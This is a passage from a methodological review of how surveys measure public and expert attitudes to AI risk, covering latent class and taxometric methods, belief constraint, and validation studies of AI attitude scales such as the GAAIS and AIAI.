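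One distribution of this shape has a coefficient of 0.569, although it has a single peak and no camps. Rounding is also a problem, because if many people type 10% or 50%, the answers have several spikes that reflect this habit.

Two peaks in the distribution of opinion don't prove that there are two kinds of people. People's opinions can vary along one dimension with few people in the middle, as might happen after a bitter public argument.

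### Latent classes and profiles

Other methods use all the answers at once. Latent class analysis is used for categorical answers, such as yes or no, and latent profile analysis for continuous ones. Both assume a categorical latent variable, as *An introduction and tutorial to model-based clustering in education* (2023) explains, whereas factor analysis and item response theory assume a continuous one. The researcher chooses a number of classes, and the software then estimates the size of each class, its typical answers, and the probability that each respondent belongs to it.

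Suppose respondents fall into two equally large classes, worried and relaxed, and answer six yes-or-no items. Worried respondents have an 80% chance of saying yes to each item, and relaxed respondents have a 20% chance. Each yes multiplies the odds that a respondent is in the worried class by four, and each no divides them by four. Someone with four yeses and two noes therefore has odds of 16 to 1, or a 94% chance, of being in the worried class. This calculation assumes that the items are unrelated within each class. If two of them are near-copies, it counts the same evidence twice.

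To choose the number of classes, researchers fit models with one class, two classes and so on, then compare them, usually by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). A lower BIC is better. It falls as the fit improves and rises with the number of parameters. *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of the Child Behaviour Checklist* also uses a test of whether each added class improves the fit, and entropy, which measures how clearly the model sorts people into classes, with values above 0.80 counting as clear.

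None of these criteria tests whether classes are the right model. If worry is a single dimension, the items that measure it correlate, but a standard latent class model doesn't allow items to correlate within a class. It can account for the correlation only by dividing the dimension into classes, such as low, medium and high worry. Simulations by Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, showed that researchers who fit only class models to data from a continuous factor may find too many classes, and those who fit only factor models to data from a mixed population may find too many factors.

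If one class scores higher than another on every item by about the same amount, the classes probably differ only in degree. Classes whose profiles cross may differ in more than degree, for instance if one group fears loss of control but not job losses and another fears the reverse. *Probing the overarching continuum theory* used an algorithm to sort children with autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) into groups. The groups seemed to differ in severity, so the study then tested for a dimension.

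Skewed answers also create false classes. Latent profile analysis usually assumes a bell curve within each profile, so fitting one lopsided distribution takes two or more profiles. Raw P(doom) figures are very lopsided, so the method could easily produce a small class of "doomers" in a population whose views vary smoothly. Converting the probabilities to log odds first would reduce this risk, though answers of exactly 0% or 100% have no finite log odds.

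Spikes of identical answers are just as troublesome. *Zero Replacement and Latent Profiles in Short Media Diaries* (2026) compared models with one to eight profiles of media use. A more flexible model had a better BIC, but only because it put people who had recorded nothing into a tiny profile of their own with almost no variance. The researchers kept a stricter model for their main results. In a survey about AI risk, people who type 50% because they have no idea could form a similar "camp".

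The number of profiles also depends on how much variation the researcher allows within each one. *Analysis of the 24-Hour Activity Cycle* (2023) sets out four options, ranging from equal variances across profiles and no correlations to separate variances and correlations for each profile. Experts can disagree even about published results. Two critics argued that the latent classes in a 2016 study of American nationalism did not fit the data. Paul DiMaggio and a co-author replied in *Mapping culture with latent class analysis* that the critics had misunderstood the models and how to use them well.

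### Camps with differences of degree inside them

Factor mixture models combine the two approaches. They place each person in a class and also give them a score on a continuous factor, so one member of the worried camp can be more worried than another. *Comparing factor mixture modeling and conditional Gaussian mixture variational autoencoders* describes two common versions, both of which keep the item loadings the same across classes. One version lets the classes differ only in their average factor score, with no variation within a class. The other also lets people's scores vary within each class.

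Researchers can compare dimensions and groups more fairly by fitting pure factor models, pure class models and mixtures of the two to the same answers. In simulations with continuous data, Lubke and Neale could usually identify the true structure this way, provided the classes were far enough apart and each had enough members. According to McCrea's (2012) summary of their later work, the true structure is harder to identify with ordinal ratings, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and fit measures tend to indicate too few classes. Sterba (2017) found that the way researchers fill in missing answers can also affect the comparison. This would matter in AI surveys, where many people skip questions about probabilities.

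The best-scoring model can also be meaningless. In *Symptoms and prevalence of common mental disorders in a heterogenous outpatient sample*, the best-scoring mixture had four classes, one of which contained nobody. The next best had five classes and failed three significance tests, so the researchers settled on three classes. *Exploring Sensory Subgroups in Typical Development and Autism Spectrum Development* cites a more basic objection, that there may be no good answer to how many groups exist unless the groups hardly overlap.

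Common rules of thumb from simulation studies are about 500 respondents for a latent class analysis and 300 for the taxometric tests described next. The number of respondents in the smallest group matters more than the total. If 10% of AI researchers form a camp, a survey of 500 researchers would include only about 50 people from that camp.

### Taxometric tests

The psychologist Paul Meehl and his colleagues developed taxometric analysis to find out whether a difference between people is one of kind or degree. A taxon is a category with a real boundary, as *Illustration of Step-Wise Latent Class Modeling With Covariates and Taxometric Analysis* explains. The method uses at least two items, and often three or more, to assess whether the data look categorical or dimensional.

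One procedure, MAXCOV, uses the covariance formula above. The researcher sorts respondents by their answers to one item, divides the range into short intervals, and calculates the covariance between two other items within each interval. If there are two camps, nearly everyone in the lowest intervals is relaxed and nearly everyone in the highest is worried. If 5% of the people in an interval are worried and the camps are 1.5 standard deviations apart, the covariance there is 0.05 × 0.95 × 2.25, or 0.11. In the middle, where the camps mix equally, it is 0.56, so a plot of the covariances has a hump. If there is one dimension and no camps, the plot should be roughly flat.

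Real plots are messy, so researchers simulate one set of categorical data and one set of dimensional data that resemble the real answers, then see which set produces plots closer to the real ones. They often report the result as an index from 0 to 1, where values well below 0.5 favour a dimension.

*Dimensional Latent Structure of Callous-Unemotional Traits in German Adolescents* applied the test to traits such as lack of guilt and empathy. For one set of three items, the index averaged 0.32, which favours a dimension. The correlations also favour a dimension. The three items had an average correlation of 0.31 across the whole sample and 0.27 within the larger of the two supposed groups, so separating the groups reduced it only slightly. But the supposed groups were on average only 1.16 standard deviations apart on these items, less than the 1.25 the test normally requires, so the test might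 have missed a real boundary.

Taxometric tests are designed only to detect classes and do not assume bell curves, according to *Latent class detection and class assignment* (2010). They can still fail when items are badly skewed, because the plot then rises at one end, much as it would for a small extreme camp. They are also built to find a single boundary, which makes them harder to use on theories with three camps. *Categories or dimensions?* (Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have made only limited use of these tests even on autism, ADHD and language disorders, conditions for which the existence of distinct categories is still debated.

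### Constraint in the public and among politicians

All these methods assume that people's answers have some structure. The political scientist Philip Converse doubted that most people's political opinions do. *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (Converse, 1964) compared how candidates for the US Congress in 1958 and a cross-section of the public answered similar questions about issues such as jobs, housing and foreign aid. The table gives the average strength of the link between pairs of answers, from 0 (no link) to 1 (the maximum).

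| Pair of answers | Candidates | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Two domestic issues | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Two foreign issues | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| One domestic and one foreign issue | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| An issue and party preference | 0.39 | 0.11 |

The candidates' domestic and foreign views correlated more strongly than the public's views on two domestic issues did. Converse thought the public's table of correlations was too disorganised to be worth a factor analysis.

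He also thought that constraint comes less from logic than from other people. A few thinkers combine ideas into a package, and others learn "what goes with what", often without learning why. This could explain Heninger's general factor of doom without appealing to mood or good reasoning. Newcomers to a forum on AI safety may learn there that short timelines, difficult alignment and weak governments belong together. If so, people who have never read the forum would show much less constraint.

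A questionnaire can create some constraint by itself. Converse describes an experiment in which William McGuire scattered logically related statements through a long questionnaire for students. Nobody pointed out the connections, but the students answered more consistently when they retook it a week later. An AI survey that asks about timelines, then alignment, then extinction might have a similar effect.

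### Replies about measurement error

The main reply to Converse is that bad questions make sensible people look confused, because random error weakens the correlations between their answers. If two answers have the same reliability, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by that reliability. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) argued in *The Strength of Issues* that averaging several items on the same subject removes much of the error and reveals stable opinions.

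How much correcting for measurement error raises the public's figure depends on the reliability one assumes. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimates that 76% of the variance in answers to modern issue questions is valid, which would raise Converse's figure of 0.23 for domestic issues to only about 0.30. But in an American survey that interviewed the same people in 1972 and 1976, their answers to single economic questions correlated at only 0.43 across the two years. If all that instability were error, the true figure would be 0.23 / 0.43 = 0.53, the same as for the candidates. This calculation is rough because it mixes surveys, Converse used a different kind of coefficient, and the candidates' answers also contained error. Still, it shows why the two sides argue so much about instability.

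Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing “What Goes with What”*, found evidence that much of the instability in people's answers is real. Averaging four economic items raised the correlation between the 1972 and 1976 answers from 0.43 to 0.61. They then divided people by whether they knew which presidential candidate stood further to the left on each issue. With all four items averaged, the correlation was 0.88 among people who knew this on every issue and 0.36 among those who knew it on none. If poorly worded questions were the main problem, both groups' answers should have been unstable. They conclude that only about 20–40% of citizens hold stable views on many policy issues. Their evidence doesn't show whether knowing which positions go together makes opinions stable or whether people with firm opinions learn which positions go together.

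*Static stability and evolving constraint* disagrees, calling the public's apparent instability and incoherence "both overstated and outdated". It finds considerable stability in surveys from the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s, and more ideological thinking over time. *Who's to blame for survey instability?* supports the further possibility that much of the instability comes from randomness in human behaviour itself. Whichever explanation is right, AI surveys should ask several questions about each belief and repeat them with the same people.

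Converse distinguished static constraint, in which people's beliefs correlate, from dynamic constraint, in which changing one belief leads a person to change others. Cruxes depend on the dynamic kind. In survey experiments on the public and on political elites, Coppock and Green (2022) found that changing one attitude does not necessarily change related ones, even among people whose attitudes correlate. They suggest that elites may stay consistent partly because others scold them when they don't. Keskintürk (2025) writes in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies* that researchers regularly test for dynamic constraint and rarely find it. So even if beliefs about timelines and risk correlate, new evidence about timelines may not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

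### Belief networks and shared ways of linking issues

A belief network represents each belief as a point and each correlation between two beliefs as a line, with thicker lines for stronger correlations. It uses the same correlation table as a factor analysis and also measures how central each belief is. Boutyline and Vaisey's *Belief Network Analysis* (2017) applied this method to the structure of attitudes.

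The map can't separate camps from dimensions. In the six-item example, both produce fifteen lines of 0.36. Some networks instead use the correlation that remains between two items after accounting for all the others, but that is also the same in both cases, at 0.15 for every pair. Centrality is also easy to misread. For Converse, a central belief was one that stays the same while others change to fit it. A belief with the thickest lines on the map may not have that role, and a single survey can't show which beliefs would change.

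Network analysis and factor analysis usually assume that everyone links the issues in the same way. Goldberg (2011) dropped that assumption in *Mapping shared understandings using relational class analysis*. His method groups people who agree about which issues belong together, even if they hold opposite opinions on them.

An invented example shows the difference. Three people rate their worry about four dangers from 1 to 5.

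| Person | AI escapes control | Terrorists use AI to make a virus | AI is biased in hiring | Criminals use AI for fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Cara | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Ana and Ben disagree about catastrophes, but both distinguish them from everyday harms. Their answers correlate at −1. Cara distinguishes between dangers that come from the AI itself and those that come from its users, and her answers have a correlation of 0 with Ana's and Ben's. Correlational class analysis, the sociologist Andrei Boutyline's revision of Goldberg's method, ignores the sign of these correlations and groups people whose answers correlate strongly with one another. It would put Ana and Ben together and Cara in a different group. A group can therefore contain both sides of an argument, unlike a camp in the ordinary sense.

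*Improving the Measurement of Shared Cultural Schemas with Correlational Class Analysis* (Boutyline, 2017) tested correlational class analysis and Goldberg's method on 5,000 simulated surveys in which the correct groups were known. On a scale where 1 is a perfect answer, correlational class analysis had a median accuracy of 0.87, against 0.74 for Goldberg's method. Both did badly when people's ratings varied little from one item to the next, with medians of 0.31 and 0.07 in the 5% of simulations with the least such variation. This is a serious limit for AI risk, because a general factor of doom would produce people who rate every danger 5, and answers that don't vary can't be correlated with anyone else's.

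The methods also give different results on real data. Goldberg's method found three groups in a 1993 survey of Americans' musical tastes. Boutyline's method found four, two of which matched groups Goldberg's had found, and it fitted the data better.

### What a survey of philosophers found

Philosophers, like AI experts, argue professionally about questions with no agreed answers. In *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2013) invited all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading departments to answer 30 questions on subjects such as free will, God and whether moral facts exist, and 931 did. Respondents could accept a view or lean towards it, and Bourget and Chalmers scored the answers from −2 to +2.

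The strongest correlation, 0.56, was between two closely related beliefs, that moral facts exist and that moral judgements can be true or false. The fiftieth strongest was still 0.24. This suggests more constraint than Converse found in the public, though the measures differ and these are the strongest of about 2,000 correlations.

Bourget and Chalmers then ran a principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. Parallel analysis suggested seven components, and they named five:

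- anti-naturalism, which combines belief in God, a non-physical mind and a strong form of free will;
- objectivism, about morality and beauty;
- rationalism, the view that people can know some things without evidence from the senses;
- anti-realism, about truth and science;
- externalism, which holds that facts outside the mind help determine what people think and whether their beliefs are justified.

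The seven components explained 43% of the variance in the answers. If all 30 answers had been unrelated, any seven components would have explained about 23%, so there was real structure. The five named components explained 34%, so Bourget and Chalmers's remark that these five issues seem to determine "much of one's position" is generous. The largest component explained only 8%, but this doesn't rule out a general factor, because they used a rotation that spreads the variance across components and keeps them uncorrelated.

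The five named components hardly changed under other methods. The other two did change, and one of them oddly combined views about teleportation, time and moral duty. PhilPapers' *Factor analysis*, which used a different rule for when to stop, also found versions of the same five. This is good evidence that the five are stable, at least for these 30 questions. The scoring may have weakened some links between answers. On Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, it placed the 23.5% of respondents who said they were not familiar enough with the issue halfway between the two answers. Many respondents to a survey on AI takeoff would also not know the issue well enough to answer.

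Bourget and Chalmers did not test for camps, but their figures allow a rough check on one, the specialists in philosophy of religion, who made up only 5% of respondents. Of those who chose a side on God, 21% of the specialists were atheists, compared with 87% of other philosophers. Specialising in religion correlated at 0.35 with belief in God and at 0.26 with belief in the strong form of free will. By the covariance formula, the gap between specialists and everyone else contributes 0.35 × 0.26, or about 0.09, to the correlation between those two beliefs. The whole correlation was 0.385, so the gap accounts for roughly a quarter of it, and the rest comes from differences within the two groups.

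## Attitude scales tested on the general public

Psychologists have built many scales of attitudes to AI but disagree on how many dimensions those attitudes have. Olpak (2026), in *Contemporary AI attitude scale research*, reviewed 51 studies of such scales from 2022 to June 2026 and found structures with between one and six dimensions. Scales with the same number of dimensions can also measure different things. For example, one scale with two dimensions separates positive from negative attitudes, while another separates AI's effects on operations and staff from its clinical benefits.

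### The General Attitudes towards AI Scale

*Initial validation of the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2020) introduced one of the most widely cited scales, the GAAIS. Schepman and Rodway wrote 16 favourable and 16 unfavourable statements about AI, and in May 2019 they asked 99 UK workers to rate each one from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

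An exploratory factor analysis left 12 positive items, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting", and 8 negative ones, such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Parallel analysis supported two factors, one for each kind of item. Cronbach's alpha was 0.88 for the positive subscale and 0.83 for the negative one. Researchers reverse-score the negative items, so a high score on either subscale means a favourable attitude.

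The two factors correlated at 0.59. Schepman and Rodway then tested whether a general factor could justify adding up all 20 items. It accounted for 48% of the variance that the items shared, far below the 85% they required, so they advise against a single total. But their item selection may have exaggerated the split. They dropped seven items that correlated poorly with the others, four with low loadings, and one that loaded about evenly on both factors. Removing an item like the last one makes the factors look more separate. A sample of 99 is also small for estimating the loadings of so many items.

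The result held up in a larger sample. In *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, Schepman and Rodway (2022) ran a confirmatory analysis on answers collected from 304 UK adults in 2021. A two-factor model fitted well (RMSEA = 0.032), and much better than a one-factor model. The alphas were nearly unchanged at 0.88 and 0.82, and the factors correlated at 0.40. Individual items were less stable. For example, "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically" loaded at 0.74 in the first study and 0.41 in the second.

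The scale did less well in Spain. In *Spanish Adaptation and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Arees, Guntín and colleagues (2025) gave a translation to 644 people recruited through social networks in 2024. The original two-factor model had an RMSEA of 0.082 and missed their standards on three other measures of fit. The researchers lowered the RMSEA to 0.069 by dropping four items and letting three pairs of items correlate beyond what the two factors explained. The subscales of the shortened version had alphas of 0.84 and 0.81, and the factors correlated at 0.48. A one-factor model fitted far worse, with an RMSEA of about 0.13. Yet alpha for the whole scale was 0.85, which again shows that a high alpha is not evidence of a single dimension.

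One of the three pairs, "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people" and "I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous", is relevant to the study of AI risk. People's answers to these two statements had something in common beyond a general dislike of AI. This shared element could be a narrower fear of catastrophe, although two items are too few to establish a dimension.

The newest version of the scale has ten items. *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (Schepman and Rodway, 2026) selected them using three earlier samples of about 300 people each, then tested them on a representative sample of 500 UK adults from 2024, for a total of 1,406 participants. The items again formed a positive and a negative subscale. Because factor analysis helped to select the items, their good fit shows that the short scale works as designed, but it is weaker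 evidence about how the public's attitudes would divide if the questions were different.

### The AI Attitudes Inventory

The AI Attitudes Inventory (AIAI), published in 2025, began with 96 candidate items. Its developers took 44 of them from two older questionnaires about robots, including the Frankenstein Syndrome Questionnaire, and changed "robots" to "AI". They wrote the other 52 with some help from AI tools, to cover subjects such as privacy and the creative industries. In January 2024, 604 US adults aged 18 to 89 rated all 96 items.

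The developers first tried to make a single scale. They reversed the scores of the 54 negative items and ran a Rasch analysis, which assumes that all the items measure one dimension. They removed the worst-fitting items a few at a time until the rest fitted the model. This eliminated 82 items and left 14, all of them positive. The developers suspected that the wording was partly responsible. Each time negative items were removed, the set became more positive, and the remaining negative items fitted it less well.

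The developers therefore started again and analysed the 42 positive and 54 negative items separately, cutting each set to eight. Most of the rejected items fitted the model badly, but the developers removed one positive item because the youngest respondents agreed with it more than the oldest did, even when their overall attitudes were equally positive. They also removed two items about becoming too dependent on AI because hardly anyone could disagree that "something bad might happen".

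The final subscales are very consistent, with alphas of 0.93 for the positive items and 0.91 for the negative ones. One positive item is about AI's potential to make the future greener. Negative items include "I am worried that AI could lead to a loss of privacy for individuals". With the negative items reverse-scored, the two subscales correlated at only 0.29, and the developers concluded that positive and negative attitudes are distinct constructs.

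That conclusion needs some care because the developers had already separated the positive and negative items before the final analyses, so those analyses could not have found a dimension that included both. The two sets also differ in wording. Four of the eight positive items begin "I believe", while six of the eight negative ones begin "I am" followed by "concerned", "afraid" or "worried". To make each subscale fit the Rasch model, the developers had to treat items with the same opening as a block. The difference between the subscales may therefore partly reflect the difference between what people believe about AI and how they feel about it.

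### Shorter and narrower scales

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI) has five items, two on acceptance and three on fear. It is the only one of these general scales with a statement about extinction, "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". Such short subscales are not very reliable. *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* reports alphas of 0.65 for acceptance and 0.66 for fear.

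Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, criticised the ATAI for focusing on extreme outcomes and wrote five milder items, each rated from 1 to 10. Four were favourable, such as "I believe that AI will improve my life", and the fifth was "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". In a sample of 230 UK adults, the threat item correlated weakly with the others and the analysis suggested two factors. Grassini dropped the threat item, and a single factor then fitted the remaining four items adequately in a sample of 300 US adults.

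The ATTARI-12, introduced in *Attitudes towards AI*, combines twelve items on thoughts, feelings and behaviour into one score for a person's general attitude towards AI. Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski published the narrower Threats of AI scale in 2021. It measures fear of AI, and they tested it in three areas of application.

### One dimension or two

The AIAS-4 is weak evidence for a single dimension, because Grassini reached that result by removing the only negative item. The AIAI's first Rasch analysis also found one dimension only after all the negative items were removed. The correlation between positive and negative attitudes in scales that include both is better evidence. The table reverses the negative items, so a correlation of 1 would mean that liking AI is simply the opposite of disliking it.

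| Scale | Sample | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIS, first study | 99 UK workers, 2019 | 0.59 |
| GAAIS, second study | 304 UK adults, 2021 | 0.40 |
| GAAIS, Spanish version | 644 people in Spain, 2024 | 0.48 |
| AIAI | 604 US adults, 2024 | 0.29 |

All four correlations are well below 1, and measurement error does not explain the gap. Correcting the AIAI's correlation for the unreliability of its subscales raises it only from 0.29 to 0.32.

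The gap exists partly because many of the positive and negative statements are compatible. In the first GAAIS study, 86 of the 99 workers agreed that AI has many beneficial applications and 75 agreed that it threatens people's job security, so at least 62 agreed with both. Only 21 found AI sinister, so they weren't simply agreeing with everything. A person can expect both benefits and harms from a technology without feeling torn about it, though Schepman and Rodway describe the public's attitudes as ambivalent.

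Wording is another possible reason for the split. Every item on the GAAIS's positive subscale praises AI and every item on its negative subscale criticises it, so the direction of the wording matches the supposed dimension exactly. Arees and colleagues acknowledge that this could have created an artificial factor and that they could not control for it. They also found that the negative GAAIS subscale correlated at 0.80 with fear on the ATAI but only at 0.46 with acceptance, which shows that the split is not peculiar to one scale. Wording could still contribute to it, because the ATAI divides its items in the same way.

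The AIAI's figures show how large such an effect would have to be. Its alphas imply an average correlation of about 0.59 between items on the same subscale, and the correlation between the subscales implies an average of about 0.19 between a positive and a negative item. A single attitude and a habit of agreeing could together produce these figures if every item loaded 0.62 on the attitude and 0.45 on the habit. That would be a strong habit, but the AIAI's answer options may encourage it, because four of the five express some degree of agreement and the fifth is "Not agree at all".

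The respondents also filled in a questionnaire about their recent depression, anxiety and stress. More distressed people scored slightly higher on both positive and negative attitudes to AI. When the two subscales are put on the same scale and added, the total measures how much a person agrees with statements about AI of either kind. This total correlates at 0.31 to 0.37 with the three measures of distress. Subtracting negative from positive attitudes measures how favourable a person is overall, which correlates with distress at only 0.02 to 0.11. The developers suggest that distressed people may be more alert to both the benefits and the risks of AI. A simpler explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any questionnaire, including one about their own distress.

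The results for education suggest instead that the two subscales measure separate attitudes. Respondents with a postgraduate degree scored 5.6 points higher on the positive subscale than those with a high school education or less, a difference of more than half a standard deviation, but education made no significant difference on the negative subscale. If both subscales measured a single attitude, both scores should have differed with education. A habit of agreeing with statements could hide the effect on the negative subscale only if highly educated people had it more strongly, which seems unlikely.

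The most direct test of wording effects is to add factors for wording to a statistical model and see whether the fit improves, but the few results conflict. *Personality traits measured by the HEXACO personality inventory and the dark triad* tested a 12-item scale of students' attitudes to generative AI. A model with a general factor and additional factors for content fitted significantly better than a single factor, but adding factors for wording did not significantly improve the fit further (*p* = 0.23). In a Chinese version of the ATTARI-12, however, whether an item was positive or negative mattered much more than whether it concerned thoughts, feelings or behaviour, the three components the scale was meant to cover. *Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence* reports that the items divided into positive and negative factors, while the three components correlated with one another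 above 0.98, making them practically indistinguishable.

The split is probably partly real and partly a product of wording. People who see more benefits in AI tend to see fewer drawbacks, but the link is loose enough that a single score would lose a good deal of information. None of these studies can show how much of the split would remain if the items were better matched. To test this, a researcher could ask about the same outcome in both directions, for example whether AI will improve healthcare and whether it will make healthcare worse, and include in the model a factor for the tendency to agree with statements regardless of content. If the two answers were still far from opposite, wording could not be the main explanation.

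These analyses also look only for dimensions of attitude, not for groups of people with similar attitudes. The AIAI's developers suggest using latent profile analysis next to find out whether positive and negative attitudes are opposites for some groups and independent for others.

### Comparing groups, countries and languages

Most tests of measurement invariance compare men with women. The Spanish GAAIS was invariant across gender at every level, including the level needed to compare average scores. *General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* also reports invariance across gender for the Hungarian version. The Chinese ATTARI-12 was invariant across gender and across students of different disciplines. The developers of the AIAI found no items in its final subscales that worked differently by gender, age, education or region of the United States.

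There is much less evidence across countries and languages. Researchers have found the GAAIS's two factors in the UK, Germany, China, Italy, Korea, Turkey, Hungary and Spain, which suggests that people in many places answer positive and negative items differently. But finding two factors separately in each country is only the first step in testing invariance, and it doesn't justify comparing the countries' average scores.

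The versions of the GAAIS don't have the same items. The original has 12 positive and 8 negative items, and the Spanish version has 10 and 6. The Chinese version has 8 and 7, according to *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*. Scores are averages over these items, so a difference between the Chinese and Spanish scores could come from the items alone.

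The item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" had a loading of only 0.31 in the second UK study, fitted weakly in Hungary, and was among the four that Arees and colleagues dropped in Spain. An enthusiast who uses AI every day may agree with it from experience, while someone who dislikes AI may never have seen it make a mistake. Thurstone would have rejected such a statement because people with opposite attitudes can accept it.

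Consistent reliability across countries does not make their average scores comparable. Arees and colleagues cite a review of 19 studies from Asia, Europe and the Americas that found average alphas of 0.86 for the positive subscale and 0.83 for the negative one. Those figures show that answers to the items on each subscale tend to correlate. They would be just as high if people in one country were more inclined to agree with every statement, which would distort any comparison of averages. Olpak calls for more work on invariance and cross-cultural validation.

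### What the scales leave out

Of the 45 items in the GAAIS, the AIAI, the AIAS-4 and the ATAI, one is about extinction (the ATAI's statement that AI will destroy humankind) and one is about loss of control (the GAAIS's statement that AI might take control of people). A few others are similar but don't specify the harm, such as the AIAI's "I am concerned that AI will harm humanity and society". None of the items is about when AI will reach any level of ability, or about what governments or companies should do.

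The first pool of 32 GAAIS items had a little more on these subjects, including "Society will just let Artificial Intelligence take over" and a proposal to ban AI systems from making life-or-death decisions, which 67 of the 99 workers supported. Neither is among the final 20 items.

Researchers usually build a scale by keeping the items that correlate best with the rest, so if most of the items are about whether AI is useful and pleasant, a question about catastrophe will tend to drop out. The AIAS-4 lost its threat item this way. That item's weak correlation with the others suggests that people's hopes for AI in their own lives are only weakly related to whether they think it threatens humanity. This procedure would tend to hide a separate dimension of concern about catastrophe, if there is one.

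The loss-of-control item kept in the GAAIS is only loosely connected to general attitudes. In the first study, the two factors together left 78% of the variance in answers to it unexplained. In the second study, its loading was 0.59, which leaves about 65% unexplained. Some of the unexplained variance is random error, but some may reflect a real difference between disliking AI and expecting to lose control of it.

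A person who fears an AI takeover can even score as unusually relaxed about AI on the GAAIS. For example, an AI researcher might strongly agree that AI is dangerous and that it might take control of people, but strongly disagree with the other six negative items. These items are reverse-scored, so the researcher would get 1 on two items and 5 on six, for an average of 4.0. The average in the second UK study was 3.1, so the researcher would score as much less negative about AI than most people. If the researcher also enjoyed using AI, the positive score would be high too.

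In their first study, Schepman and Rodway tested the scale against people's comfort with 42 uses of AI taken from newspaper stories. Helping to detect life on other planets was among the most acceptable uses, and listening to people's conversations to predict the breakdown of their relationships was the least acceptable. Comfort with these uses strongly predicted GAAIS scores. This supports reading the scores as a measure of general acceptance of AI, but it doesn't show that they measure beliefs about extinction, timelines or policy.

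Adding items about catastrophe to a set of mostly positive and negative statements about AI would not necessarily reveal more structure. Hadlington, Binder and colleagues (2023), in *The use of artificial intelligence in a military context*, began with 29 statements about AI in defence, including that it would threaten human existence and lead to a new arms race. After analysing the answers of 1,590 people, they kept 15 items, which formed one factor for positive outcomes and another for negative ones. To find out whether people distinguish between kinds of danger, a survey needs several items on each kind, so that each kind can form its own factor.

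Guingrich and Graziano, in *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, investigated whether the US public holds extreme attitudes about AI, such as that it is very bad, will take over the world or will replace people. They found that most participants disagreed with such statements and held more optimistic views. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that the researchers recruited 402 US residents aged 18 to 65 online in June 2023, and that half of them talked to a chatbot for at least ten minutes before answering. The article also lists "I worry that AI will take over the world" among the statements that most participants rejected.

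The answers are now more than three years old, and they measure worry rather than p(doom). Guingrich and Graziano define p(doom) as the probability that AI will take over the world, but participants responded to a statement that begins "I worry". A calm person who puts the probability at 10% could disagree with that statement, while an anxious person who puts it at 1% could agree. The study therefore shows that most of these participants did not report worrying about a takeover, but not how likely they thought one was.

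Temperament may also have affected the answers. Participants who were more neurotic or lonelier tended to have less favourable views of AI's effects on society, while more agreeable and socially confident people were more positive. This fits the suspicion that negative answers about AI partly reflect a generally negative outlook. In the AIAI study, however, distress had almost no connection with how favourable people were overall. The two results may not conflict, because neuroticism is a lasting trait and the AIAI study asked about distress in the past week.

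## Surveys that ask people to rate many AI risks

General attitude scales have hardly any items about catastrophe. A survey can fill that gap by listing many possible effects of AI, from biased hiring to human extinction, and asking people to rate each one. Psychologists developed this method in the 1970s to study how people judge hazards. They found that a few dimensions could summarise the ratings, but those dimensions usually describe differences between hazards rather than differences between people.

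### Maps of hazards

The method is called the psychometric paradigm. In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine qualities, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily;
- how soon it takes effect;
- how well the people exposed to it understand it;
- how well science understands it;
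- how far people can control it;
- how new it is;
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers;
- whether people have got used to it or dread it;
- how severe the consequences are.

Many of these qualities go together. For example, people tend to see the risks they take voluntarily as well known and controllable. To reduce the qualities to a few factors, researchers average each hazard's ratings over all respondents, correlate the qualities across hazards and run a factor analysis. Studies have repeatedly found three factors: dread, unfamiliarity and the number of people exposed. Each hazard then has a place on a map with these factors as its axes. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* introduces the largest data set for such maps, which covers 1,004 sources of risk, including AI.

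A map like this can show that people dread nuclear power more than vaccination, but not how people who dread nuclear power differ from those who don't. In the invented example below, three people rate three AI risks from 1 to 7 for dread (the first number in each cell) and unfamiliarity (the second).

| Person | Fraud using AI | AI bias in hiring | Loss of control of AI | Person's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
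| Dina | 1, 3 | 3, 5 | 5, 7 | 3, 5 |
| Emil | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Farah | 3, 1 | 5, 3 | 7, 5 | 5, 3 |
| Risk's average | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |

In the bottom row, the risks that people dread most are also the least familiar, and the correlation between dread and unfamiliarity is 1. In the right-hand column, the person who feels the most dread finds the risks most familiar, and the correlation is −1. A researcher who had only the bottom row would conclude that dread and unfamiliarity are a single dimension, and would wrongly expect whichever of Dina and Farah feels more dread to find the risks less familiar.

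Real data show a milder version of this problem. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007), a study of people in Santiago, Chile, found that the usual dimensions explained less of the variation in perceived risk when the researchers analyzed individual ratings instead of averages across people. The dimensions also explained less when used to account for differences between people instead of differences between hazards. The two effects were about equally large. *A New Look at the Psychometric Paradigm of Perception of Hazards* (Siegrist, Keller and Kiers, 2005) noted that most studies had used averages, and recommended methods that allow for differences between people.

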